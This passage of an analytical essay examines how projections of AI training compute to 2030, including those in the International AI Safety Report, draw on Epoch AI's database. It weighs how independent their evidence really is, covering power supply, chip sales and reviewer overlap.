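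Most of the projections borrow something from Epoch AI, but they borrow different things:

| Projection | What comes from Epoch AI | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 3,000x | Growth rate and data on past models | Nothing in the calculation |
| Bengio and colleagues, 10,000x; Hobbs and colleagues | The whole figure | Nothing in the calculation |
| Bengio and colleagues, 125x | Unknown, as it has no reference | Unknown |
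| Pilz and colleagues | Three of the four authors | Public reports on about 500 supercomputers |
| Dean | Trend in chip performance | Suppliers' production plans |
| Europe 2031 | China's share of AI computing | Dean's forecast, an estimate of lithography machines |
| Kumar and Manning | Past training compute | Dean's growth rate for one company |

The assessment reports have depended on Epoch AI from the start. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced Epoch's chart of training compute. In the 2026 edition, the section on capabilities by 2030 introduces 89 new references, of which Epoch AI published 17 and its researchers co-wrote three more. Those 20 include the sources for the section's figures on training compute, the cost of a training run, algorithmic efficiency and the stock of text.

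If the Safety Report and Epoch AI give the same growth rate, that confirms only that the writers copied it correctly. Suppose an estimate might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Three separate teams with that much uncertainty, working from different evidence, could average their results (on a logarithmic scale) and reduce it to a factor of about 1.5:

2^(1/√3) ≈ 1.5

If three reports repeat one team's estimate, the uncertainty is still a factor of two.

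Repetition can also make a claim sound firmer. Epoch AI wrote that chip production would likely suffice but that its projection carried "significant uncertainty". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites the same study for the view that enough chips for a run of 2e29 FLOP is "highly plausible". The stronger wording is defensible, because even the low end of Epoch's range for chips allows a run half that size, and the middle allows a run more than four times that size. But a reader who found 2e29 in the DeepMind paper, the Safety Report and the OECD's work could easily mistake one study's estimate for three independent ones.

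The people involved also overlap. Besides Anson Ho in the 2026 writing group and Jaime Sevilla among the reviewers, Bengio and colleagues list Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project as informal reviewers. One of the core writers, Nestor Maslej of Stanford, has edited the AI Index, which takes its compute data from Epoch AI. Sayash Kapoor, who was in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are prominent sceptics of rapid AI progress. The section cites their argument that organisations and regulators take years to adapt to new technology, but that argument concerns AI's effects and doesn't test estimates of training compute, such as the figure for Grok 4.

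Wide review also did not catch every error. The 2026 edition cites three references for its claim that shortages delay chip components, and one of them is a paper on sign-language datasets. Reviewers would have had even less reason to recalculate a growth rate than to open that paper.

The two reports are also linked through Google DeepMind, which commissioned *AI in 2030* and reviewed the Safety Report. Epoch AI sells custom research and advisory services, and names OpenAI and DeepMind among the organisations whose leaders trust its work. Epoch's growth rate predates the commission, so there is no sign that DeepMind influenced it. But DeepMind helped pay for the forecast, so it is poorly placed to check it independently.

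### Evidence with other origins

Some of the evidence comes from outside Epoch AI, even where Epoch's analysts later process it. The best single-model example is Meta's account of Llama 3.1 405B. Extending the trend from that model also gives 2e29 FLOP for 2030, so the on-trend figure doesn't depend entirely on the uncertain GPT-4 estimate, although the growth rate still comes from Epoch's database.

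Companies also disclose facts about their hardware and finances. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chip count from the power capacity that OpenAI published. Google doesn't reveal how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other services, so Epoch AI can say only that DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, including internal projections from December 2025 that Anthropic labelled "optimistic". These sources are independent of the model database, but their quality varies widely.

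Chip sales data are firmer than estimates for individual models because Epoch AI builds its sales database from financial reports and company disclosures, and another team could repeat the work from the same documents. Converting revenue to computing power requires assumptions about prices and the mix of chips sold, but an error there wouldn't affect the estimates for Grok 4 or GPT-4. Sales data don't include how much of the hardware went into one training run.

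On electricity, even the 2024 feasibility study relied mainly on outsiders. To estimate that US data-centre capacity could grow 15% a year, Epoch AI used several sources:

- SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip and data-centre industries, had recorded growth of about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023.
- Dominion, the largest electricity provider in Northern Virginia, was planning for 10% to 15%, and a smaller Virginia utility, NOVEC, expected 17%.
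- Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' power consumption would grow 15% a year to 2030.

None of these forecasters needed to know any model's training compute. But their figures share a weakness, since a utility that expects more data centres may just be counting the developers' own plans. EPRI later forecast 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest training run, but this figure is less independent because EPRI wrote that white paper with Epoch AI. The International Energy Agency's projections are a better outside check, although they cover whole data-centre fleets.

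An expert panel supplies the most useful comparison. Bengio and colleagues cite a Forecasting Research Institute survey whose median forecast is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The US produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If output stayed at that level, AI's share would be:

477 GW × 0.074 ≈ 35 GW

The feasibility study estimates that a run of 2e29 FLOP would draw about 6 gigawatts. Scaling that figure in proportion gives the power for the other totals:

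| Largest run (FLOP) | Power needed | Share of the panel's 35 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1e29 | 3 GW | 9% |
| 2e29 | 6 GW | 17% |
| 5e29 | 15 GW | 43% |
| 1.5e30 | 45 GW | 128% |

On these numbers, the panel's forecast would allow a run of 1e29 or 2e29 FLOP. A run of 1.5e30, the 3,000-fold figure counted from Grok 4, would need more power than the panel expects all AI in the US to use. Growth of 2% a year in US electricity output would raise the 35 gigawatts only to about 40. More efficient chips, a run longer than the study's 216 days, or the use of data centres abroad would help more. The comparison isn't wholly independent, because the 6 gigawatts come from Epoch AI and some of the panel had probably read its forecasts. But the 7.4% is a separate judgement about the future, and it fits the lower totals much better than the highest one.

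### One well-kept database, or several?

Epoch AI is a good source to rely on because a growth rate compares old models with new ones, and the same rules have to apply to both. If different teams had estimated GPT-3 and Grok 4, any difference in their methods would look like growth or hide it. A twofold difference, spread over five years, would change the measured rate by about 15%. Several smaller databases with different rules could easily give a less accurate growth rate than one large database.

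Epoch AI also lets anyone reuse its database with credit, so outsiders can test the choice of models and the shape of the fitted line without Epoch's help. This is how Clancy and Naugle could take the same models and calculate a very different growth rate from the median.

Epoch AI's central result has also held up as new data came in. In 2022 its analysts found that training compute for notable models had grown about 4x a year since 2010, and after two more years of releases they still found growth of 4x to 5x a year. Epoch AI has also published arguments against its own trend, including You's warning about the laboratories' growing share of the world's chips, which suggests that it isn't only trying to defend one forecast.

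Reanalyzing the same data can't reveal errors in it. Clancy and Naugle could choose a different average, but they had to use the same FLOP figure for each model. If Grok 4 really used 2.5e26 FLOP, every total calculated as a multiple of its compute would halve, whichever report published the multiple. All the forecasters also lack the estimates missing since July 2025, so none can fill the gap with another's data.

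Different trends from the same organisation may not be separate evidence either. According to Epoch AI, training costs have grown 3.5x a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49x more performance each year since 2023. Together these give:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

The compute growth implied by training costs and chip prices is very close to the 5x a year that Epoch AI measures directly. The chip prices are partly separate evidence, but analysts usually estimate a run's cost from its chips and training time, which also go into its FLOP estimate. Overcounting the chips would raise both estimates, and the two trends would still match.

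A second team could check Epoch's estimates without rebuilding the whole database. The current growth rate comes from the five largest language models at each date since 2020, so new estimates for a few dozen models might be enough. The team would have to work from developers' papers, hardware records and power data without looking at Epoch's entries first. For older models such as GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, the two sets of estimates should agree closely because the developers published the details. For GPT-4 and Grok 4, the second team would have to guess many of the same missing facts, and only the developers could settle a disagreement.
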